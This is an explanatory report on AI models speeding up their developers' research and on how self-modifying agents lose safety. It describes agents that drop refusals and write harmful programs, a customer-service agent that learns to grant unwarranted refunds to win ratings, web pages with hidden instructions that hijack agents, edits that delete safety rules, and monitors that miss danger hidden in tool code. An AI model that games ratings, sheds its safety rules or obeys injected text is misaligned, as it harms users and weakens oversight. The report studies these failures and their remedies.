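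AlphaEvolve's kernel reached full-scale training, while most new architectures stay in small experiments, because a kernel is easier to test. Engineers can time a kernel on the real chip in moments and check its output against a known answer, but they can judge an architecture only after training a model with it. Few organisations can afford many trials at the size of a leading model. Two that can, Anthropic and OpenAI, published figures in 2026 on how much of their research their own models were doing.

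## Anthropic and OpenAI in 2026: models that help build their successors

When a developer uses its best model to help build the next one, engineers ask the current model to write training code, run experiments or look for faults in the data. The engineers decide which ideas to keep and start a training run. The new model can help build its successor only after that run has finished.

This is self-modification only in a broad sense, because the process depends on the company's staff and computers as well as its models. Models and people both propose changes, and a mixture of small experiments, benchmark scores and human judgement determines which are accepted. Any of these steps can delay the rest, so a model that writes code ten times as fast won't necessarily produce a successor ten times as soon.

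The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* uses the term "recursive self-improvement" only for an AI that designs and develops its successor without human intervention. The broader definition also covers cases where people remain involved. Whether self-improvement in this broader sense is already under way depends on how fast the models are improving, and why.

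### How METR measured Anthropic's progress

The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. From 12 August to 29 October, its staff studied Anthropic's internal data on training, computing power and benchmark scores. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of two and a half full-time people and included about 15 interviews. METR took no payment but had free use of Anthropic's models.

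METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR was very uncertain, and said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast.

The main measurement behind this conclusion is the AECI, Anthropic's version of an index created by Epoch AI. The index combines many benchmarks into one capability score. A plain average wouldn't work, because developers don't run every model on every benchmark and older benchmarks become too easy. The index instead uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that estimates the ability of each model and the difficulty of each benchmark together. A common form of the calculation is:

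expected score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. If a is 0.1, a model with a capability of 160 should score 73% on a benchmark with a difficulty of 150, and 27% on one with a difficulty of 170. Either result implies the same capability, so the index can rate a model that has taken only one of the benchmarks. According to the notes in *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, so its scores aren't directly comparable with Epoch's public ones.

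The notes describe detecting acceleration by fitting two connected straight lines to the scores over time and dividing the slope of the later line by the slope of the earlier one. If scores rose by 10 points a year before the break and 19 points a year after it, the ratio would be 1.9. METR estimates a ratio of 1.9 for Anthropic since October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

Unreleased models affected this result. The Indian Express reports that METR saw scores for three of them, code-named Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4, whose training runs ended between July and October 2026. The technical document accompanying Claude Haiku 5.5 had given an acceleration of 1.7. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains that METR's figure is higher because it includes newer models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepts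 that someone looking only at public models could see one jump, at Claude Mythos, and no other change in the rate of progress, but he argues that the internal models rule out that reading.

Bot Mutiny also reports that METR's estimate of the ratio ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on analytical choices, and was 1.4 when METR included models from all developers. METR offered two explanations for the lower figure. The index may have scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, or other developers may tune their models more closely to benchmarks.

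Unusually slow early progress would also inflate the ratio. In the example above, raising the earlier slope from 10 to 13 points a year would lower the ratio from 1.9 to about 1.5, with no change in recent progress. METR says that Anthropic's growth between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually low. It also warns that the index concentrates on tasks whose answers are easy to check, which could make overall progress look faster than it is. However, the index has sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world.

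### Why more computing power doesn't explain the change

Anthropic used more computing power to train its newer models, but it had been increasing the amount for years. Steady growth in training compute would keep adding about the same number of points a year, so compute could explain the steeper line only if its growth had sped up. METR saw Anthropic's figures for compute in each kind of training and was confident that faster growth hadn't caused the acceleration.

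Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, worked out what this implies for research. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) treats a model's overall capability as the product of two things:

effective compute = training compute × compute multiplier

The compute multiplier measures how much more efficiently algorithms and architectures use the same hardware. If a new method gets the same result with half the compute, the multiplier doubles.

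Suppose growth in training compute and in the multiplier each used to add 5 points a year to the index, for a total of 10. If the total is now 20 and compute still adds 5, the multiplier must be adding 15, three times as much as before. If the multiplier had supplied two thirds of the old growth, it would need to grow 2.5 times as fast. In either case, software research must have sped up by more than the index did. Cotra's estimate for a doubling is between those two figures.

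Several things other than AI could have caused the acceleration. Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, lists a hiring spree, a large new source of data and a research breakthrough. She reports that any of these may have started it, but that they can't explain why it has lasted. METR also thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025.

Its best guess is that AI now accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If the rate has risen from 1 to 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.72 of the extra 0.9, and Anthropic would still be moving at about 1.2 times its old rate without the additional help from AI.

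### What the public can't check

The 80% figure is the hardest part of the assessment to judge from outside. Anthropic had the right to redact any information that wasn't already public, and METR says the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, including most of the reasoning behind the 80%. METR acknowledges that the public therefore has to rely on its judgement far more than would be ideal. Its researchers also disagreed with one another and weren't sure how to combine the evidence.

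Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions make METR's work harder to check. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and might give other developers "a roadmap" for going faster. Both reasons are plausible, especially the second if the findings are right. But Anthropic was also preparing to sell shares to the public that month, and investors may like to hear that its research is speeding up. METR's independence only partly addresses this concern, because Anthropic decided which supporting evidence people could see.

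McCandlish said many of METR's conclusions matched his own, although he found it hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He also summarised METR's finding that AI can't yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. In METR's interviews, Anthropic's staff said the gains came mainly from AI assisting people, though METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon play a larger part.

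### From faster coding to faster research

Anthropic's employees gave much higher figures than METR did. In informal Slack polls, staff who used the company's most capable internal model estimated on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. That was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5.

METR treated these polls as very weak evidence because people answered them with little effort and one person's productivity gain isn't the same as a gain for the company. In May, METR (2026) had already criticised a survey in an earlier Anthropic risk report. Its objections included the small sample, the framing of the questions and the difficulty people have in estimating such gains, which earlier research had shown.

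It also isn't clear what "12 times as productive" means. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, the AI safety group Redwood Research considered an earlier claim of fourfold productivity. Taken literally, the claim would mean that Anthropic gained as much from AI as it would if every technical employee did four hours of work in each hour, at everything from coding to meetings. Redwood thought a gain that large was very unlikely.

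Code output is a more objective measure, but it covers only part of the job. Anthropic reported that in the second quarter of 2026 its contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Thomas Kwa, a METR researcher, tried to convert this into total research output. Kwa (2026) found that if each line of code is as useful and concise as before, standard economic models all imply that coding agents alone more than double what a researcher gets done. Some of his colleagues disagree, and the assumption about quality is a large one, because a model that writes 80 lines where a person would have written 10 also produces eight times as much code.

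Cotra approached the same quantity from the other direction by asking how much more labour a doubling of overall progress would take. Researchers have to test their ideas, so the output of research depends on computing for experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, a simple economic model gives:

research output = √(labour × experiment compute)

With experiment compute fixed, doubling research output takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Cotra estimates that labour would need to increase four to nine times at the start of the acceleration. Faster research also uses up the easier ideas sooner, so she raises her estimate for the present to about ten times.

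| Quantity | Estimated increase | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per day | 8 times | Anthropic's count for the second quarter of 2026 |
| A researcher's total output | More than 2 times | Kwa's economic models, with coding agents alone |
| Staff productivity | About 12 times | Informal Slack polls |
| Research labour needed to double progress | About 10 times | Cotra's model |
| Growth in capability scores | 1.9 times | METR's analysis of the AECI |

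The figures conflict less than they seem to, because each later step dilutes the gains from the one before. Cotra notes that her figure of ten is close to the twelve in the staff polls. The match is only weak evidence, since her calculation assumes that AI caused most of the doubling and the polls are themselves poor evidence.

Someone who doubts a tenfold increase in labour could argue that AI caused less of the acceleration than METR thinks, or that research depends less on experiment compute than Cotra's model assumes. If output depended only on labour, tripling labour would triple output.

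### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its set of rules for dangerous capabilities, has a threshold for this kind of acceleration. As Cotra describes the version in force since July 2026, overall capabilities must be advancing, or be about to advance, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. AI must also be a plausible cause of the speedup, rather than faster growth in compute or other inputs. Rodriguez explains that by then Anthropic plans to monitor everything that happens inside its AI development and to have made its models harder to steal.

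In August, Anthropic said in the public version of its report that AI had made its research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Benzinga (2026) reported that the company had become less confident in this view because its most concrete tests were becoming too easy to register further improvement. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version gave a central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but called it plausible that the true figure was above two.

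METR calculated from the private report that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the early-warning threshold.

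In September, Anthropic published an automation index in a post on measuring the pace of AI development. By the company's count, Claude "led" 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. Humans still supervised Claude when it led a task. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The company had not yet seen a sustained doubling in its rate of progress.

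The index measures how much of the work Claude leads, not how fast the work gets done. If Claude's 26% took no time and everything else took as long as before, the whole job would take 74% of the old time, making it about 1.35 times as fast. If METR's estimate of the pace is roughly right, and AI caused most of the change, much of the gain must come from AI helping with work that people still lead. This fits what Anthropic's staff told METR.

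Mowshowitz quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and automates nearly all of it by the end of that year. Such a forecast is uncertain, despite the index's rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, because the index has a short history and the work that people still lead may be the hardest to hand over.

In early November, Anthropic said in its filing for the share sale that it "may imminently meet" the policy's threshold. Cotra interprets METR's report as showing that the company has already crossed it. That seems reasonable, though the report doesn't quite settle this. The policy refers to overall capabilities and the fastest earlier rate, while METR measured well-specified tasks against the period from March 2024 to October 2025. If Anthropic had sustained a faster pace at some earlier time, the ratio relevant to the policy would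 be lower.

McCandlish promised a report with the company's analysis, including where it stands against the policy. On 24 November, Marketplace's *What happens if AI becomes its own successor?* (2026) linked to a TechCrunch story. According to that story's headline, Anthropic warned that it was "very close" to self-building AI. Self-building AI would go well beyond doubling the pace of research that people still direct.

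### OpenAI's "High" and "Critical" thresholds

OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, has two levels for AI self-improvement. In the April 2025 version, a model reaches the High level if its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with how they worked in 2024. OpenAI placed GPT-6.2 Astra at this level on 17 November 2026.

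Critical means that AI research is fully automated. One sufficient sign would be an agent that does a research scientist's work at a superhuman level. The other would be a jump between model generations, such as from OpenAI's o1 to o3, in a fifth of the time it would have taken in 2024, with that pace sustained for several months.

High describes the help each researcher gets, while the second sign of Critical describes the speed of the whole company. A company could reach High and still be far from that sign of Critical. If researchers spend most of the week waiting for experiments to finish, giving each of them an excellent assistant may hardly change when the next model arrives.

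Cotra's model gives a rough idea of how far away a fivefold pace is. If we again assume that compute and software each used to add 5 points a year, a fivefold pace would mean 50 points a year. With compute still adding 5, software would have to add 45, nine times as much as before. With fixed experiment compute, that would take 81 times the research labour. The real figure could be very different, but even the upper end of METR's estimate for Anthropic, 3, is well below a fivefold pace.

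In September 2026, before GPT-6.2 Astra, OpenAI said in its post *Research acceleration* that its measurements showed it had built an "automated research intern". By this it meant a system that can do well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set the priorities. Help Net Security reported that more than half of the successful agent tasks lasting four to eight hours had still needed human intervention. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, and The Indian Express quotes it as saying it is "making strong progress" towards that goal.

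The writer Ramez Naam was unconvinced that AI was setting off runaway progress. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, also from September 2026, he read OpenAI's results on real research tasks as flat. If newer models were transforming research, they would probably do visibly better on the company's own research problems.

METR's report, published two months later, weakens the general version of this argument because METR found an acceleration that is much harder to see in public models. The report can't resolve Naam's point about OpenAI, since METR examined only Anthropic. Its lower figure of 1.4 for all developers is also consistent with other companies having sped up much less. A similar investigation inside OpenAI would be the obvious way to find out.

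### Can the feedback sustain itself?

Better models do more of the research, which speeds it up, but each discovery also leaves harder problems behind. Whether progress keeps accelerating after its pace doubles depends on which effect is larger.

Suppose a developer takes six months to double the efficiency of its software. The next doubling requires h times as much research, because the easier ideas are gone. Meanwhile, the improved models raise the amount of research the developer can do each month by a factor of r. The time for each doubling is then:

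next time = last time × h/r

If h is 1.5 and r is 2, the doublings take 6, 4.5, 3.4 months and so on. Under the formula, any number of doublings fit within 24 months, which is an intelligence explosion in Good's sense. If h is 1.5 but r is 1.2, they take 6, 7.5 and 9.4 months. In this second case, AI still helps and each model is better than the last, but progress slows unless people add more staff or computers.

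The factor r includes experiments as well as labour, so it can stay small even when AI does much more of the thinking. In Cotra's model, quadrupling labour without adding compute for experiments only doubles the research. *Will AI R&D automation cause a software intelligence explosion?*, an analysis from the research group Forethought, treats limited compute for experiments as one of two main obstacles to self-sustaining feedback, along with the months it could take to train each new generation.

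Suppose a new model takes three months of research and three months of training. Ten times as much research per month would cut the cycle from six months to 3.3, but no further increase could bring it below the three months needed for training. Forethought replies that better algorithms have historically made both experiments and training runs more efficient. Developers could use those gains to shorten training runs, so the three-month limit might also shrink. Forethought concludes that the obstacles would slow progress but might not stop it from accelerating.

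AlphaEvolve's improvement to Gemini's training is a small real example of such a gain, but at 1% it would hardly move the limit.

METR looked for obstacles of this kind at Anthropic and found no evidence that algorithms, training compute, experiment compute or data would seriously hold back progress over the next 12 months. It said it wasn't confident in this conclusion, and that its view of several possible bottlenecks had changed more than once as it learned more. Anthropic redacted the detailed analysis, as Mowshowitz points out, so outsiders can't tell how close any of the limits might be.

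The 1.9 figure can't settle the question either, because it relies on a straight line fitted to the scores since October 2025, which assumes a constant rate. The result could be the same whether a developer sped up once, thanks to good AI assistants, and then kept to that faster rate, or was still accelerating. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which would favour continued acceleration, but that evidence is harder to assess than the overall ratio.

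Cotra argues that even a steady rate should be taken seriously. Anthropic's human workforce is growing at roughly its old pace, and faster research uses up easy ideas more quickly, so AI must supply more and more of the labour to keep progress at twice the old rate. If the faster rate has lasted a year and compute growth hasn't sped up, AI's contribution has probably been growing too. This supports the recursive claim that better models help more with research, but it doesn't show whether that help grows fast enough for progress to keep accelerating.

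Cotra writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation reaches superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, within a year. Mowshowitz says that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. Neither presents these outcomes as certain, and both calculations depend on r staying above h through changes that nobody has yet observed. One year of data from one company is weak evidence for such predictions. Still, sceptical researchers' forecasts haven't been accurate so far. Mowshowitz notes that Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had expected AI to speed up progress by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and METR's own team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration.

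If the next few models score above the line METR fitted, without faster growth in compute, the case for compounding will be much stronger. If they stay on the line, AI has made research faster without yet making it accelerate further. Faster research is a problem for safety in either case because, as Rodriguez observes, shorter cycles leave less time to check each new model before it helps build the next one.

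## What happens to safety training when a system changes itself

A system that changes itself can become less safe without anyone intending it. If the test for accepting a change measures only task success, a change that weakens the system's refusals can pass, because weaker refusals don't lower the score.

Suppose an agent's standing instructions include the line "Ask before deleting files", and a new version of the agent leaves it out. The acceptance test has 40 tasks, none of which involves deleting anything, and both versions have a 50% chance of solving each one. The new version will score higher about 46% of the time by luck alone, and if the system keeps every version that scores higher, the line will be lost. If asking for permission slowed the agent down, the line is even less likely to survive.

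Wang, Xia and colleagues (2026) write in *SAGE* that agents that edit their own instructions usually follow a rule like this. *SAGE* proposes keeping an edit only if a statistical test shows that it reliably wins more tasks than it loses. That would prevent most deletions that are kept by luck, but the line would still disappear if removing it really helped the agent finish more tasks.

Even a safety test can miss the loss of a written safety rule. If the model already tends to ask before deleting files, removing the rule that requires it to ask has no visible effect. The loss matters only later, for example when the developer switches to a model without that habit. *Masked Erosion* (2026) calls this a masked deletion and points out that it passes checks of the agent's behaviour under the current model.

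### The misevolution experiments

In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) introduced the term "misevolution" for harmful behaviour that an agent acquires through its own adaptation. They looked for it in agents that change their weights, memory, tools or workflow.

To study changes to weights, they tested versions of Alibaba's Qwen2.5, with 7 and 14 billion weights, that had trained themselves with Absolute Zero, a method in which a model writes coding problems and learns by solving them. They also tested AgentGen, a version of Llama 3.1 with 70 billion weights that had trained on planning tasks it had generated. All the models became less safe, although the self-made training data contained nothing openly harmful. When the researchers repeated the training on two of the smaller models and tested them every 10 steps, safety declined gradually over 200 steps.

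SEAgent, which operates a computer and practises on tasks it has failed, showed the change most clearly. It refused harmful instructions and avoided phishing sites before training itself, but afterwards it carried out the instructions and clicked on the sites.

To test memory, Shao and colleagues used a similarly named coding agent, SE-Agent. It ran on Qwen3-Coder, a model with 480 billion frozen weights, and spent three rounds solving software problems and writing down strategies. To test workflow changes, they used a program called AFlow, which spent 20 rounds rearranging the steps a Qwen2.5-72B agent follows when it writes code. They then asked both agents to write harmful programs.

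| What changed | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights (SEAgent) | Unsafe tasks completed | 39.5% | 55.3% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Harmful requests refused | 99.4% | 54.4% |
| Memory (SE-Agent) | Successful attacks | 0.6% | 20.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Harmful requests refused | 36.3% | 5.6% |
| Workflow (AFlow) | Successful attacks | 54.4% | 83.1% |

An attack succeeds only if the agent produces the harmful program. After building up its memory, SE-Agent stopped refusing about 45% of the requests, but fewer than half of those turned into successful attacks.

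The AFlow result is the most instructive because the new workflow looks harmless. It has the model write three separate answers and then picks the best one. The original agent refused 36.3% of harmful requests. If the three attempts were independent and the program chose a refusal only when it had nothing else, the new agent would refuse:

0.363³ ≈ 4.8%

The measured rate was 5.6%. The match may be partly luck, since a model that refuses a request once will often refuse it again. But the calculation shows how a step that improves ordinary code can remove most refusals without changing the model. Shao and colleagues also found that selection favored more detailed answers, such as working malicious code over a harmless simulation.

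The experiments on tools have no comparable measure of how safe the agents were beforehand. In 25 pairs of tasks, an agent first made a tool for something harmless, such as unpacking an archive, and then met a similar task where the tool could be dangerous, such as an archive designed to overwrite files elsewhere on the computer. Averaged over eight models, the agents acted unsafely in 65.5% of cases. In another test, agents examined public software in which the researchers had hidden malicious code, and even the best model rejected only 7.3% of this software. These results show that adding tools exposes an agent to new dangers, but they don't show that the agent became worse at spotting them.

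### Learning from harmless tasks

Memories of harmless tasks can make an agent less safe. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents*, let agents collect lessons only from harmless web and household tasks, then gave them harmful tasks. With all seven models and on all three benchmarks, the agents carried out more of the harmful tasks than before they had the lessons. On one web benchmark, the rate rose from 37% to 50% for GPT-4o and from 17% to 23% for Claude Sonnet 4.5.

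A longer prompt can also change a model's behavior, so the researchers replaced the lessons with extra instructions of the same length. GPT-4o's rate was 38% with these instructions, compared with 51% with lessons it had collected during use, so the content of the lessons must have caused most of the rise. The lessons describe how to get things done, but not when to stop. Giving the agent more of them at once made it even less safe.

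Part of the rise came from greater competence. In some cases, the lessons mainly taught the agent to format its commands properly, which let it complete a harmful task it would previously have failed. This explained 39% of the cases in which Claude went from safe to unsafe on the household benchmark, but only 9% on the web benchmark. The agent hadn't lost any safety training in these cases, though the harm it could do was just as real.

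An agent can also learn bad behavior from high ratings. Shao and colleagues simulated 100 rounds of customer service with an agent that remembered its past actions and ratings. It behaved well until some time after round 50, when it granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating. By round 60 it had begun to treat refunds as a way to earn good ratings, and its safety score had fallen sharply.

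*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a risk report from Shanghai AI Laboratory, describes tests of 11 newer models on 40 cases of this kind. In customer service, ten of the models gave unsafe answers at least 90% of the time with a memory, and nearly all of those ten gave none without one. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave no unsafe answers in any of the four fields tested, with or without a memory, though it did become less safe in Zhao and colleagues' tests. The models were given ready-made memories, so the experiment measures how readily a model follows a misleading record, not how often an agent would produce one by itself.

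The report also repeated the tests on tools. Agents reused a self-made tool unsafely in 24% to 56% of cases, depending on the model, and accepted 82% to 95% of the software with hidden malicious code.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) compared agents that could change themselves with otherwise identical ones that couldn't. The agents acted as personal assistants to a fictional user with 89 files of emails, calendars, health records and other data. The self-changing agents could revise their instructions, memory or tools in response to feedback on ordinary tasks, but never received feedback on safety. They then failed 316 of 720 safety tests, while those that couldn't change themselves failed none. One agent had built a tool that hid private details only on request.

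The fixed agent's zero failures overstate its safety, because the researchers searched for tasks that it handled safely and the self-changing agent didn't. A fairer comparison counts every version of every task they tried. By that measure, the self-changing agents failed 32% of attempts and the fixed ones 24%, a much smaller difference but still too large to be explained by chance. The self-changing agents were also more useful, completing 47.2% of the final tasks, compared with 35.7% for the fixed ones.

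### Why the agents on Moltbook didn't get worse

Liu and colleagues found no loss of safety in one of their experiments. They ran agents for 48 hours on Moltbook, a social network where AI agents post and comment. The agents used OpenClaw, an open-source scaffold that keeps an agent's core instructions in a text file called SOUL. Agents can edit this file, and some did in response to what they read.

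The researchers took the file that an agent running on MiniMax-M2.1 had edited and gave it to agents running on four models. They then tried to hijack these agents with 30 web pages. Twelve contained hidden instructions, and 18 imitated trusted sites, such as banks, to get the agents to hand over secret keys.

| Model | Successful attacks with the original file | With the edited file |
|---|---|---|
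| MiniMax-M2.1 | 1 of 30 | 0 of 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 7 of 30 | 4 of 30 |
| Qwen3-235B | 11 of 30 | 10 of 30 |
| Qwen3-32B | 16 of 30 | 10 of 30 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the improvement to what the agents had read. Of the 100 most popular posts on the forum, 34 discussed safety and 12 discussed attacks, which the researchers took as a sign that humans heavily influenced the forum. An agent that reads warnings about scams for two days may well write itself a note to be careful.

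This explanation is plausible, and Zhao and colleagues' results support it. When they added lessons about refusing harmful tasks to an agent's memory, its safety declined less. An agent's safety may therefore depend more on what it learns from than on whether it changes itself.

But the Moltbook experiment differed from the others in ways that could explain the result. Its agents had no task score to improve, so they had no reason to drop precautions that slowed them down. Its tests measured resistance to trickery, while most of the misevolution experiments measured whether an agent would refuse its own user, and an agent that becomes warier of strangers may still write malware for its owner. The result also depends on a single edited file and 30 tests per model, which is enough to rule out a large drop in this kind of safety but not a modest one.

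*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It argues that when a closed group of agents learns only from its own output, rare safe behaviour disappears because it is missing from the samples they learn from. For example, if one message in 1,000 shows an agent refusing something dangerous and each generation learns from 500 messages, there is a 61% chance that a generation's sample contains no refusals. The paper finds signs of this decay in Moltbook's logs and calls it a "systematic inevitability".

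That is too strong for evidence from a qualitative reading of logs. The argument also assumes the group is isolated, and if Liu and colleagues are right about the human influence on Moltbook, it wasn't. Both papers could be correct if safety decays in a closed group but survives where people keep bringing it up.

### Forgetting, a flawed score, or self-protection?

Safety can decline during self-modification for at least three reasons, which call for different remedies. New training may overwrite the system's safety training. The system may keep unsafe changes because they raise a score that doesn't measure safety. Or it may deliberately protect its goals from people trying to correct it.

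Forgetting in this sense requires the weights to change, so it can explain only the results for Absolute Zero, AgentGen and SEAgent. The slow decline over 200 steps looks like forgetting. Shao and colleagues suggest that safety training is shallow because developers usually add it late. But self-training also rewards a model for solving whatever problem it meets, so a flawed score could have contributed. An experiment that mixed a few refusals into the training data without changing the reward would help separate the two causes.

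A flawed score is the best explanation for the AFlow result. The model's weights stayed frozen, and the program chose the workflow only for its coding score. The refund agent also fits this explanation, with customer ratings as the score. The memories in Zhao and colleagues' experiments fit less closely, because they weren't selected using a single number. They came only from tasks where acting was right, so the agent had no examples of a good refusal.

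None of these experiments shows a system deliberately protecting its goals. That would take evidence that an agent foresaw a change to its goals and acted to prevent it, for instance by behaving differently when it expected its answers to affect its training. Liu and colleagues write that they watched for agents that kept up a helpful appearance while exploiting the score, but they report only how many answers were unsafe, which can't reveal a motive.

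Agents that started with the most security-conscious version of the SOUL file tended to leave it unchanged. This could look like self-protection, but the file told them to put security first and verify what they read, so they may just have been following instructions. The falling refusal rates also count against the idea that these agents were guarding the values their developers had trained into them. An ideal goal-preserving agent would have rejected a workflow that made it refuse less.

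A system can become hard to correct without any such motive, as the learner described earlier does by giving human corrections less and less weight. Wang and colleagues, whose position paper describes that learner, call this "structural incorrigibility". They demonstrate it only in a small artificial example and acknowledge that they haven't confirmed it in deployed systems.

### How well do the remedies work?

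The simplest remedy is a reminder in the prompt. When Shao and colleagues told SE-Agent to treat its memories as references and make its own decision, its refusal rate rose from 54.4% to 66.9%, recovering 12.5 of the 45 points it had lost. A similar reminder in the AFlow workflow recovered 7.5 of the roughly 31 points lost. Retraining one Absolute Zero model on safety after it had trained itself raised its share of safe answers from 59.5% to 62.75%, which was still below its level before self-training.

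The effect of reminders also varies by model and task. When Liu and colleagues warned agents that downloaded code might be unsafe, the share of malicious software that Gemini 3 Pro accepted fell from 95% to 3%, while Kimi K2's share only fell from 88% to 87%. A reminder about misleading memories eliminated GPT-5.2's unsafe answers in sales, but its rate of unsafe answers in customer service stayed at 100%. The same reminder made two other models worse in sales.

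A more direct approach is to include safety in the acceptance test. The system would keep a change only if the new version did better at its tasks and still refused harmful requests. The test would also need harmless requests, because the refusal lessons that protected Zhao and colleagues' agents also made them refuse reasonable tasks.

Each new version's safety should be compared with the original version's rather than its parent's. If a test lets each version refuse 2 percentage points less often than its parent, the refusal rate can fall 40 points over 20 versions without any version failing. Even a good rule protects only what it measures. In the poisoned-benchmark experiments, a general security test failed to remove a specific flaw.

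There is still little direct evidence for safety tests of this kind. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) describes one check that runs when an agent rewrites a skill (a saved procedure). Across six models, the check reduced the measured rate of attacks from 20–42% to below 2%, but it also lowered the rate at which agents reused harmless programs by up to 11.7 percentage points. The survey recommends running the old and new versions on a fixed set of requests before accepting any change, and holding back a new version if it asks for confirmation less often or gives itself more access.

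Retesting after each change would catch a gradual decline like the one in Absolute Zero. It is less reliable when an agent's memory changes with every conversation, since the refund agent went from safe to unsafe within ten rounds. A continuous monitor could catch failures between tests. Das and colleagues built one that reads an agent's reasoning and blocks answers that seem likely to cause harm. It stopped 56 of 79 harmful answers and wrongly blocked 11 of 113 safe ones. It did worst when agents had changed their tools, catching only 55% of harmful answers, because the danger was in the tool's code and the reasoning looked normal.

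Rollback, which means restoring an earlier version, works well for text and code, and for weights if the developer has kept a full copy. Lin and colleagues note that weight changes can't be reversed precisely, which matters when a developer wants to remove one bad lesson and keep the good ones learned since. Rollback also can't undo what the agent has already done, such as paying out refunds. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (2026) therefore recommends spending limits and separate authorisation for actions with serious consequences.

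Human approval is a common recommendation with little evidence behind it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) advises developers to test each new skill in isolation and have a person approve it before the agent can use it for real tasks. It also advises them not to let agents in production change their weights at all. This is sensible, but approval relies on the reviewer recognising a dangerous change. Few people would object to "write three answers and choose the best", yet that change removed most of the AFlow agent's refusals. Reviewers would do better with a list of the requests that the new version answers differently.

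Developers can also prevent a system from changing some of its parts. *Masked Erosion* compares several rules, including one that restores the original safety text after every edit. This prevents an agent from deleting the text, but the agent can still write something else that outweighs it. In *SEABench*, agents that revised their instructions often added a rule to "always" do something for "all future" tasks, and that rule took priority over the safety notice at the top. AFlow didn't change the model's safety training, but the agent still refused far less often.

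Limits on what an agent can do are harder to get around than protected text. If the payment system rejects any refund above a set amount without a manager's approval, the agent can't issue a larger one on its own, whatever it has taught itself about ratings. Such limits have to sit outside the part that the agent edits, and they have to cover the ways it actually changes itself. Lin and colleagues tried 40 attacks on Hermes, an open-source agent designed to evolve, and Hermes's built-in security scanner blocked one of them.

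No single remedy has restored safety completely in these experiments, and researchers have hardly tested them in combination.

### How US and EU rules treat software that changes

Regulators have faced a version of this problem with medical software. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews a medical device before a company can sell it, and a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness normally needs another review. This process is poorly suited to software that improves by retraining on new data.

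In 2022, Congress allowed the FDA to approve some changes to medical devices in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's final guidance for AI devices, from December 2024, a company should describe the specific changes it intends to make, explain how it will develop and test them, and assess their benefits and risks. Once the FDA approves the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application, as long as it follows the plan.

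For example, a plan might allow a company to retrain its stroke-detection program on images from new scanners and release the new version, provided that it still finds at least 90% of strokes in a reserved set of brain scans. Teaching the program to look for tumours would give it a new medical purpose and so require a new application. The guidance covers both automatic and manual updates.

The company and the regulator agree on this acceptance test before the change exists, without input from the software. The test works because the permitted changes are few and specific enough to list in advance. Such a list isn't possible for an agent that may rewrite any part of its own code.

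The EU's AI Act takes a similar approach to "high-risk" systems, a category that includes AI used in hiring and credit scoring. A provider must show that such a system meets the Act's requirements before selling it, in a procedure called a conformity assessment. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Under Article 43, changes to a system that continues to learn after it goes on sale don't count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the documents for the first assessment.

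Article 15 adds that providers of systems that keep learning must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. This duty closely fits the refund agent. The Act also requires providers to monitor high-risk systems after they go on sale.

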